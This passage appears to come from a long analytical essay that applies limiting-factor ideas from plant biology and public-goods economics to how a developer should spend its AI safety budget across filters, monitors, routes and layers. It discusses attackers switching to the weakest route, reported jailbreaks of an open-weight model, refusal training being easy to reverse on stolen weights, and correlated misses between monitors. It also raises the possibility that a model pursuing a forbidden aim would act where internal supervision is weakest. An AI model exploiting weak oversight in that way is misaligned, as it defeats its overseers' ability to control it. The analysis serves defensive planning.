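Cutting the risk on one route by some fraction cuts the total risk by that fraction times the route's share of the total. Route B accounts for about 98% of the expected successes and Route A for 2%.

| Change | Route A | Route B | Total | Fall in total |
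|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 | – |
| Halve one miss rate on Route A | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0505 | 1% |
| Block Route A completely | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Halve the miss rate on Route B | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 49% |

The improvement to Route B removes 50 times as much risk as the one to Route A. If it costs $1 million to halve a miss rate on Route A, the developer should prefer the Route B improvement at any price below $50 million. The return on Route A is above zero, so Blackman's rule is not strictly true here, but a manager who followed it would still make the right choice.

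The advantage shrinks as Route B improves. If every halving costs the same on either route, the first six should go to Route B, which brings its risk down to about 0.0008. The next should go to Route A, whose risk of 0.001 is now larger. Blackman's rule predicts this switch, but here it happens when the two returns cross, while both are still above zero.

These shares depend on the number of attempts as well as the miss rates. With 50 attempts on Route A for every one on Route B, each route would contribute 0.05 expected successes, and halving a miss rate on either route would help equally. So a developer needs to know how often people try each route, which its filters' test scores don't measure.

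Leaving a route out of the sum is worse than misjudging its share. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 warns that safety cases, structured arguments developers use to try to show that their systems are acceptably safe, may cover only some of the threats. A safety case limited to Route A would put the chance of success at 0.1% per attempt, which would be accurate for the chatbot but would leave out any other route.

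Dividing up a permitted amount of risk raises the same issue. *CENTRY* (2026), which presents a model for estimating and monitoring AI risk, gives a rule that splits the total allowed probability of failure equally among three components and every future time step. It describes this equal split as easy to use but not necessarily efficient. In the two-route example, suppose the developer will accept 0.02 expected successes. An equal split allows 0.01 for each route, so Route B's risk has to fall to a fifth of its present level, while Route A uses only a tenth of its allowance. Allowing 0.001 for Route A and 0.019 for Route B meets the same total, but Route B's risk then has to fall only to about two fifths of its present level.

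### A dial between the minimum and co-limitation

The minimum and the sum look like rival theories, but a single formula contains both. Held and Manhart describe it for crops of microbes. If a and b are the yields that two nutrients could each support if the other were unlimited, the actual yield is

y = (a^q + b^q)^(1/q),

where q is a negative number. This is a version of what mathematicians call a power mean. The exponent q works as a dial. As it falls towards minus infinity, the smaller of a and b dominates and the formula turns into the minimum. Nearer zero, both nutrients matter.

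Differentiating gives a marginal return on the first nutrient of (y/a)^(1−q). The yield y is always below a, so y/a is less than one. If the first nutrient is abundant, y/a is well below one, and raising it to a large power brings the return close to zero. If the first nutrient is much scarcer than the other, y nearly equals a and the return stays near one.

An attacker needs an average of 1,000 attempts for one success on Route A and 20 on Route B. With q = −1, the formula combines these counts into 1/(1/1,000 + 1/20), or 19.6 rounds per success, where a round is one attempt on each route. This is 1 divided by 0.051, the sum of the two routes' success rates, so summing over routes is equivalent to using the formula with q = −1. Taking the minimum of the two counts gives 20.

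The table shows how much the number of rounds rises when a developer doubles the attempts needed on a route, which is the same as halving that route's risk. The last two columns use a modified example in which both routes start equally strong.

| Exponent q | Double A (1,000 against 20) | Double B (1,000 against 20) | Double one of two equal routes | Double both equal routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
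| −1 (sum over routes) | 1% | 96% | 33% | 100% |
| −5 | 0% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| −20 | 0% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When one route is far weaker than the other, the exponent hardly matters, and spending on Route B is the better choice in every row. The experiments on leaves and water fleas likewise fitted Blackman's rule where one factor was much scarcer than the other. When the routes are equal, improving one of them raises protection by a third or not at all, depending on the exponent.

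Nobody has derived q from the workings of a cell. Held and Manhart call the formula phenomenological, meaning it describes the shape of the data without explaining it, and they leave any link to particular mechanisms to future work. For a safety stack, q would also have to be measured, except in the case of the sum, where q = −1 follows from the arithmetic as long as the number of attempts on each route stays fixed.

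### Why good allocation leads to co-limitation

So it matters a great deal whether a real stack is lopsided or balanced. The idea that plants adjust until all their resources are about equally limiting suggests that a well-run stack will be balanced. The argument for this idea is economic. Bloom, Chapin and Mooney (1985), in *Resource limitation in plants*, treated a plant as a business that has to decide where to invest. Rubio, Zhu and Lynch (2003), in *A Critical Test of the Two Prevailing Theories of Plant Response*, point out that the argument assumes a common currency, such as carbon, that the plant uses to acquire every resource. A plant short of nitrogen grows more root and less leaf, which reduces its carbon intake until nitrogen and carbon limit growth equally.

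Farrior, Tilman and colleagues (2013) argue in *Resource limitation in a competitive context determines complex plant responses* that a plant limited by a single resource is, by definition, overinvesting in all the others at that moment. Carbon spent on roots that bring in surplus nitrogen could have gone into leaves.

The argument also applies to a safety budget because money is a common currency too. Suppose the last million dollars spent on a filter lowered the residual risk by 0.001 and the last million spent on reviewers lowered it by 0.003. Moving a million from the filter to the reviewers lowers the risk by roughly 0.002 at no extra cost. As the developer keeps moving money, the return on reviewers falls and the return on the filter rises, until another dollar lowers the risk by the same amount wherever it is spent. The stack is then co-limited by every measure in the budget.

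Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price. In *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws*, Yamagishi and Hatakeyama apply this idea to cells and prove that if a cell allocates its internal resources as well as it can, the shadow price of a nutrient never rises as its supply grows.

Spending settles into this balance only if returns diminish, and the product formula doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose that halving the miss rate of refusal training always cost $1 million, however low the rate already was, and halving the miss rate of a filter always cost $2 million. Either halving would halve the risk on Route A, so the developer should put its whole budget for that route into refusal training. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all three of their layers because they expect each to run out of easy improvements. They add that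 spreading money this way tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large, since a small budget may run out while the best layer is still the best use of money.

With routes, by contrast, the balance arises even at a constant price, because each improvement to Route B reduces that route's share of the risk.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that can find computing power for safety by serving its customers less or by cutting its other research. Giving safety a constant 14.77% share by serving customers less, the most that the baseline budget allows, lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.68%. Also allowing cuts to other research adds little at that budget, but it becomes useful under some other budgets and assumptions. The percentages depend on the model's inputs, but the example illustrates how a measure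 can look worthless at one budget and be useful at another.

Measures can also be balanced without being equally strong. Suppose halving the risk on Route B always costs ten times as much as halving it on Route A. Returns per dollar are then equal when Route B carries ten times the risk, 0.01 against 0.001, and a developer that kept spending on Route B until the two risks matched would waste money. Biologists similarly predict that organisms should most often run short of the resource that is hardest to obtain. *A test of balanced fitness limitations theory* (Rosenheim, Williams and colleagues, 2024) notes that engineers and economists have reached the same conclusion in their own fields. It tested the prediction that plants whose flowers take more resources to make run short of pollen more often, and found no support for it in 41 populations of flowering plants. The dataset was small, and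 the paper suggests that plants in disturbed habitats may not have reached the best allocation.

Other tests of the plant theory also gave mixed results. Rubio and colleagues grew *Lemna minor*, a small floating plant, with five doses of each of four nutrients, combined in pairs. Of 60 response curves, 23 fitted the law of the minimum, 17 fitted limitation by several resources at once and 20 fitted neither clearly. The results depended heavily on the nutrient, with 9 of the 15 curves fitting multiple limitation when the researchers varied nitrogen and none when they varied phosphorus. They point out that one mineral can't replace another and that growing more root increases uptake of all of them, so a plant has few ways to shift effort between minerals.

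A developer has a similar problem. It can move money between teams quickly, but an expert on securing model weights can't quickly switch to reviewing conversations about biology. A good allocator moves towards the balance, but many stacks of measures will be some way from it.

A stack can also be limited by one measure at a time and still benefit from strengthening several over a year. Farrior and colleagues added nitrogen and water to 36 grassland plots in Minnesota, and the plants responded to both, though not in the way either theory predicted. In the model that best explained the results, water limits photosynthesis for part of the growing season and light limits it for the rest, while nitrogen restricts how much leaf the plants can build, so more than one resource matters over the whole season. Similarly, if a developer's reviewers are the bottleneck during launches and its filter is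 the bottleneck in quieter weeks, spending on either would reduce the year's total harm.

### A balanced stack under the minimum rule

A developer that follows Blackman's rule also ends up with balanced measures, like the old forest, and then gains nothing from strengthening only one. Suppose it has a measure on each of two routes, and each measure stops 95% of attempts. Halving the miss rate on one route raises that route's protection to 97.5%, but protection on the weakest route stays at 95%. Halving the miss rate on both routes raises the minimum to 97.5%.

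If halving the miss rate on either route costs $1 million, spending $1 million on one route adds no overall protection. Splitting the same money evenly could lower both miss rates from 5% to about 3.5%, provided that half the money buys half the progress on each. The usual way of deciding a budget, in which each team argues for its own next project, would reject every project because none has a return on its own, even though the budget as a whole does.

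Under the sum over routes, strengthening only one measure in the same balanced stack still helps. Two routes with a 5% chance of success each give 0.1 expected successes. Halving one route's chance lowers the total to 0.075, and halving both lowers it to 0.05, so each project is worth funding even without the other.

The minimum formula is also least reliable in a balanced stack, because its errors, which Tang and Riley describe in *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, are most serious when supplies are comparable. A return of exactly zero on every measure is therefore more likely to come from the formula than from the stack itself. A small return on each, as in the table's q = −20 row, is more believable.

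### Fixed costs, whole projects and interference

The reasoning so far assumes that each extra dollar buys a small improvement, but many safety measures have no effect until a large sum has been spent. Suppose a programme to monitor business customers needs $3 million of software and staff before it can close its first account. Its marginal return is zero for the first $3 million and high afterwards. A developer that spent only $1 million on it would wrongly conclude that monitoring was not a limiting factor. If the developer had $4 million and two such programmes to choose from, it should fund one fully, because an even split would leave both unfinished.

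Cells have a version of this problem, because they need a minimum supply of nutrient to stay alive and only nutrient above that minimum supports growth. *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws* proves that returns on added nutrient never rise, but the proof applies only above this threshold.

Projects that can't be partly funded cause a different error. Suppose a developer has $5 million and three possible projects, each on a separate route. One costs $3 million and removes 0.012 expected successes, or 0.004 per million. The other two cost $2.5 million each and remove 0.009 each, or 0.0036 per million. If the developer starts with the best return per dollar, it buys the $3 million project and has $2 million left, which isn't enough for either of the others. Buying the two cheaper projects instead removes 0.018, or 50% more. With large projects, a developer has to compare whole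 combinations, and it may never reach a point where all the marginal returns are equal.

Measures can also hinder each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores interactions between layers, and give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic. The restrictions help contain the disease and might incidentally make a terrorist attack harder to carry out, but they might also slow research on a treatment that would stop the disease being fatal. Ecologists call two resources antagonistic when one hinders an organism's uptake or use of the other.

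In every formula above, strengthening a measure either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged, but when measures interfere with each other, strengthening one can raise the risk. In the earlier example, reviewers with time for 1,000 of the filter's 5,000 daily flags found 100 harmful users. Suppose the developer makes the filter more sensitive and it flags another 1,000 conversations a day, all harmless. The reviewers now read 1,000 of the 6,000 flags at random and find about 83 harmful users.

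## Separate routes to the same harm: where the weakest measure sets the level

The fraudster in the two-route example made one attempt on each route. When the number of attempts on each route is fixed, the risks add up. This describes accidents fairly well. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files by mistake isn't looking for the easiest way to do damage, so each kind of task adds mistakes according to how often people request it and how often it goes wrong. But a fraudster who knows that the safeguard on Route A misses 0.1% of harmful requests and the one on Route B misses 5% will use only Route B.

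The table gives the expected number of harmful outcomes from 100 attempts.

| Change | Accidents, 50 on each route | Attackers who choose the easier route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55 | 5 |
| Block Route A completely | 2.5 | 5 |
| Halve the miss rate on Route B | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Block Route B completely | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Even blocking Route A completely doesn't improve protection against attackers who can choose their route. They take the one with the highest miss rate, so overall protection equals that of the worst-protected route, as the minimum formula predicts.

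Blocking a route also achieves less when people can switch to another. If Route A let through 4% instead of 0.1%, blocking Route B would cut the attackers' successes only from 5 to 4, while evenly spread accidents would fall from 4.5 to 2. After British banks introduced chips in payment cards, criminals kept cloning cards but used them at foreign cash machines that didn't check the chip, and fraud on purchases made without the card rose.

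### Who spends too little

Often a different company guards each route, so the level of protection depends on what each chooses to spend. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) studied how much people voluntarily contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, and Hirshleifer considered two other cases. In the weakest-link case, the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people pursue a single prize and one success is enough.

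In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies these cases to computer security and explains them with a city's defences. The city's safety might depend on the total effort of everyone building a wall, on the height of the wall's lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

In Varian's model, party i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of its effort xᵢ. Its expected payoff is

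P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ,

where P is the chance that the system works and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. Each party stops when another unit of effort would cost it more than the extra protection is worth to it.

Suppose there are two companies, a unit of effort costs each of them 1, and P = F/(1 + F). A working system is worth 4 to the first company and 16 to the second.

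| Case | Effort of first company | Effort of second company | Chance the system works | Chance if they chose what is best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0 | 3 | 75% | 78% |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 50% | 68% |
| Best shot | 0 | 3 | 75% | 78% |

Under total effort and best shot, the company with more at stake makes all the effort and the other free-rides. Under weakest link, the company with less at stake sets the level. The company with more at stake would like to make 3 units of effort but stops at 1, because any more would have no effect. Even a company that cares a great deal about safety may spend little if it is sure a rival's product will stay weak.

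Hirshleifer found that people under-contribute less in the weakest-link case than when contributions add up, and under-contribute more in the best-shot case. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The table shows the largest shortfall under weakest link because the two companies have such different stakes, so it doesn't contradict these findings. In Varian's model, identical companies in the weakest-link case choose exactly the level best for them all.

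AI developers differ widely, and more of them are reaching high capability. Varian shows that when parties' costs differ, adding more parties makes a system more reliable if it depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest party's effort, because each newcomer may be the weakest yet.

Even the joint optimum in the table may be too low for society, because Varian's v excludes harm to third parties. Bengio and colleagues point out that many AI harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and a company has less reason to prevent harm that it doesn't suffer.

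Regulation can make free riding worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and specialist firms that adapt it for particular uses. If a regulator sets a weak safety standard for the specialists alone, the company can spend very little on safety and leave them to meet the standard. The finished products may then be less safe than with no regulation. In the paper's model, regulating both the company and the specialists avoids this.

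Liability can create a similar problem in the weakest-link case. If one party must always compensate the other for a failure, the compensated party has no reason to make any effort, and its neglect makes the whole system fail. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a party pays only if it falls below that standard.

### Stolen weights and internal use

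A single developer also has several routes to guard. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it on their own computers, where none of the filters on the public product apply. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access to the model, which developers give up when they publish the weights. Anyone with the weights can also often reverse refusal training easily. Both problems apply equally to stolen weights.

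The developer's own use of a model is also a separate route. Before release, its engineers may be running the model as an agent that writes code and operates the company's computers. Filters designed for customers do nothing to protect this route unless the developer also installs them on its internal systems.

| Measure | Public product | Stolen copy | Developer's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Helps | Helps, unless the thief retrains the model | Helps |
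| Refusal training | Helps | Often easy to reverse | Helps, unless staff use a version without it |
| Filters and monitoring | Help | Absent | Help only if installed internally |
| Security of model weights | Little effect | Makes the theft harder | Little effect |

Data curation, which removes dangerous material before training, is unusual in acting on every route. If several routes are equally weak, improving only one gains nothing against an attacker who can switch to another, but data curation could lower the risk on all of them at once. It probably helps less against hacking, which relies on ordinary programming knowledge that customers want the model to have.

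Delaying a model's release does not make internal use safer. During the delay, the developer's own staff and systems may be using the model more every week. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before it becomes widespread. Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to cover internal use, according to the index.

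Whether the minimum formula applies to internal use depends on the cause of the harm. If a model damages systems through ordinary mistakes, the internal and public harms add up, and better protection in either setting helps. If a model deliberately pursued a forbidden aim, it might act wherever it expected the least supervision. Weak supervision of its internal tasks could then set the level of risk, however good the public safeguards were.

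### Models anyone can download

Other companies' products are also routes to the same harm, and a developer has little control over them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors deploy systems that bad actors can exploit. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are the clearest example.

The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic published the comparison and competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, independently found that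 the safeguards on the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed help with developing cyberattacks.

A hacker can therefore turn to GLM-5.3 when Claude refuses to help. For any task that both models can do, stricter safeguards on Claude will barely slow down a hacker who knows this.

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, can still do more. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight model trailed closed ones in cyber capability by 6 to 7 months. On Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), who report these scores in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some come from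 only a few tests.

Epoch appears to have counted back from October. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so a downloadable model matched the best closed models of March or April after only about four or five months. AISI, which compares release dates, found a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

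The wait between releases is probably the more useful figure for a safety budget, because it is roughly how long a closed developer's safeguards can keep a new capability from people who would misuse it. Once an open-weight model can do something, a better filter on a closed model adds almost no protection against an informed attacker. Before then, the filter may be the limiting factor, but perhaps only for half a year. AISI cautions that its results cover only cyber capabilities, so the wait could be quite different for help with biological weapons.

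Companies also vary widely in how much attention they give to safety. For the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine of them on 37 indicators, using the American grade scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
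| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Applying the minimum rule directly, with Mistral's 0.33 as the whole industry's level of protection, would be a mistake because an attacker needs a model that is good enough for the job as well as badly guarded. For hacking in autumn 2026, the grade that mattered most was probably Z.ai's, since Z.ai made the most capable open-weight model.

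The grades are also a poor measure of how hard each company's models are to misuse, because they cover matters such as whistleblower protection and openness about policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several members of the panel share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose business users can add their own safety controls. Those controls don't stop a criminal who downloads the model and doesn't add them.

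The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some made any pause depend on what competitors do. Companies behave this way in Varian's weakest-link case, where each matches the others' effort and no one gains by exceeding it. However, fear of losing customers would lead them to do the same.

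Many levels of effort are stable in that case, including zero. Varian finds that companies can avoid the low ones if one company moves first and the others can see what it does. The others then match it, but only up to the level that the least motivated company would choose for itself. A public commitment from Anthropic could therefore help if its rivals were holding back because they expected everyone else to, but it would not change what Z.ai did if Z.ai placed little value on preventing misuse.

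Governments can add to the imbalance. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly did not cover open ones when the article appeared. For tasks that both kinds of model can do, such a review adds protection to the routes that are already better guarded.

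### How much a harder route deters

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) observes that most internet users seem to get through a year unharmed, although far more would be victims if attackers always found the weakest link. It argues that this is because large-scale attacks must be profitable on average. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

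An attacker's choice therefore depends on cost as well as on the miss rate. If s is the chance of success on a route, k the cost of an attempt and w the value of a success, the attacker will choose the route with the largest

w × s − k,

and will give up if this is negative on every route.

Suppose a successful fraud is worth $10,000 and an attempt on either route costs $5. An attempt on Route A is worth $10 − $5 = $5 on average, and an attempt on Route B is worth $500 − $5 = $495. If the developer adds an identity check that raises the cost of an attempt on Route B to $600, that attempt is worth −$100, so the fraudster moves to Route A and needs 1,000 attempts on average for one success. If the developer also raised the cost of an attempt on Route A above $10, the fraud would no longer pay, even though neither miss rate had changed.

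Varian reaches a similar conclusion for a single defender and a single attacker. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If effort costs the attacker relatively less, the defender has to make its greatest possible effort and the attacker still continues. A foreign intelligence service might value a model's weights at many times what a fraudster could gain from the chatbot, so measures that stop the fraudster may not discourage the service at all.

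Attackers also differ in how easily they give up and how much damage they would do. Suppose 100 people want help with hacking, and a better filter closes the easiest route. Of these, 70 give up and 30 download an open-weight model. Under the strict rule the filter does nothing, because another route is still open, yet it stopped 70 people. But if the other 30 would have caused nine tenths of the damage, the filter has reduced the risk by only a tenth.

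The price of running a model probably deters few hackers. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. Skill may be a bigger obstacle. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox before the fixes reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, including a realistic test environment and early trials. They also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded.

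A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch's July 2026 newsletter also describes a jump in vulnerability disclosures after the model appeared.

The Firefox experiment also shows a limit to this head start. When a developer publishes a fix before users receive it, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing updates faster. If software makers did this, the few months gained from a closed model's safeguards would prevent more harm, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

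Blackman's rule therefore holds strictly for separate routes only when each route gives the attacker the same thing at about the same cost, and the attacker knows which is easiest and can switch to it. A skilled hacking group choosing between Claude and GLM-5.3 for a task that both can do comes close to meeting these conditions, but someone who gives up after a chatbot's first refusal does not. The easiest route also differs between attackers with different skills and budgets, just as different chloroplasts in van den Honert's leaf were short of different things. So a developer can reduce the total harm by strengthening the safeguards on several routes, even if each attacker is stopped only by improvements to one.

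## Layers in sequence: when a second measure adds protection and when it repeats the first

An attacker needs only one weak safeguard when the safeguards are on separate routes, but a harmful request on a single route has to get past every layer. Comparing these layers to a chain, as people often do, is misleading because a chain breaks when any link breaks.

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and a monitor behind it misses 80%. If the two fail independently, only 8% of harmful requests get past both, so the monitor stops a fifth of the requests that the filter misses. In the worst case, the monitor misses everything the filter misses, and 10% still get through. Unless the layers interfere with each other, together they protect at least as well as the strongest one alone.

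In that worst case a single measure limits protection, as under Blackman's rule, but the limiting measure is the strongest one. Cutting the monitor's miss rate from 80% to 50% doesn't reduce the risk if the monitor still misses everything the filter misses. Cutting the filter's miss rate from 10% to 5% halves the risk.

### How far the misses overlap

Most pairs of layers probably fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. It depends on how many shared failures they have, meaning cases that defeat several layers for the same reason. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of two layers and r is the correlation between their misses, the share of harmful requests that gets past both is

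m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

The term m₁m₂ is the product for independent layers, and the rest is the effect of the overlap. To find r, a tester runs the same harmful requests through each layer separately, records 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two columns. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes the same relation as a product plus a covariance and applies it to AI systems that check software written by other AI systems.

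For a filter and a monitor that each miss 10%, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. At a correlation of 0.4, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

| Correlation | Get past both layers | Share of the filter's misses that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |
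| 1 (misses coincide) | 10% | 0% |

Tested alone, the monitor catches 90% of harmful requests whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.4, it catches only 54% of the harmful requests the filter misses, which are the only ones that matter once the filter is in place. An independent layer that missed 46% of all harmful requests would add as much protection.

The correlation between two layers' misses can be low even when the second layer adds no protection. For the filter that misses 10% and the monitor that misses 80%, r cannot rise above about 0.17, and at that value the monitor catches none of the filter's misses. The share of one layer's misses that the other catches is a safer measure.

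Two layers can also stop more than they would if their failures were independent. If a filter and a monitor each miss 10% but never miss the same request, nothing gets past both, and r is about −0.11. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a theory in which this can happen when developers build two systems by deliberately different methods, so that what is hard for one is easy for the other.

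### An improvement that adds nothing

Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive. The filter and the monitor each miss 100 of them, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. As a result, 46 requests get past both, and another 54 get past the monitor but not the filter. The developer now pays for a better monitor that misses only 50.

| What the better monitor newly catches | Monitor's misses | Get past both | Correlation |
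|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the improvement) | 100 | 46 | 0.40 |
| 50 requests that the filter already caught | 50 | 46 | 0.63 |
| A random half of its former misses | 50 | 23 | 0.28 |
| All 46 shared misses and 4 others | 50 | 0 | −0.08 |

The monitor's miss rate halves in every case, but the risk may stay the same, halve or disappear. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, reports a real addition that cut one layer's miss rate by a fifth but gave the stack no new coverage.

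The same million spent on removing the 46 shared misses would have had a very high return, so a developer that saw no benefit would be wrong to conclude that monitoring was not a limiting factor and move the money elsewhere. Extra units of carbon dioxide are interchangeable in Blackman's leaf, but the marginal return on improving a safety layer depends on which misses the improvement removes.

### Why separately built systems fail together

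Layers can have correlated misses even if they share no parts, staff or data. Suppose one harmful request in five is hard to recognise. The filter and the monitor each miss 48% of the hard requests and 0.5% of the easy ones, so each misses 10% overall. Within each group their misses are independent, so 0.48 × 0.48 = 23% of the hard requests get past both layers. That is 4.6% of all requests, the same as if the layers' misses had a correlation of 0.4.

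Littlewood and colleagues trace this explanation to a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

In the example, the average is 0.1 and the variance is about 0.036. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separately written programs will nearly always fail together more often than the product of their individual failure rates. Keeping the two teams apart does not change this, because the differences in difficulty come from the task.

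The best-known experiment on this comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

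The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities often failed together, so a shared teacher cannot fully explain the overlap. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Some were mistakes in geometry. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

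Knight and Leveson warned that the result came from one problem and might not extend to others. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The same data also show that redundancy helped. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that groups of three programs deciding by majority failed about 19 times less often, on average, than single programs. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if they had failed independently. Shared failures took away most of that expected gain, but the remaining improvement would still be valuable to a developer.

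Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same error: they calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Changing the tool or the language often made no difference, and many pairs of programs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

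Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting could not correct the common mistake when two of the three programs made it.

Any one layer in a safety stack can block a request, so a single layer with different blind spots is enough to catch a harmful request that the others miss. In a vote of three, the other two would outvote it. Any one layer can also block a harmless request by mistake, so each added layer can bring new false alarms.

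### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many filters and monitors are now language models themselves. A developer might buy the monitor from a different company than the filter, hoping to make their misses independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models make different errors. Using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

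| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. They note that a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

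The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Question writers include wrong answers that look right, and two unrelated people would also tend to choose the same one. The 60% also can't be used as r in the formula, because it describes which wrong answer two models chose when both were wrong. A filter that only labels requests harmful or harmless can miss a harmful request in just one way, by labeling it harmless.

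In another test, closer to what a monitor does, Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others. It marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. A developer that uses one model to check a closely related one should therefore expect less protection than the checker's general test scores suggest.

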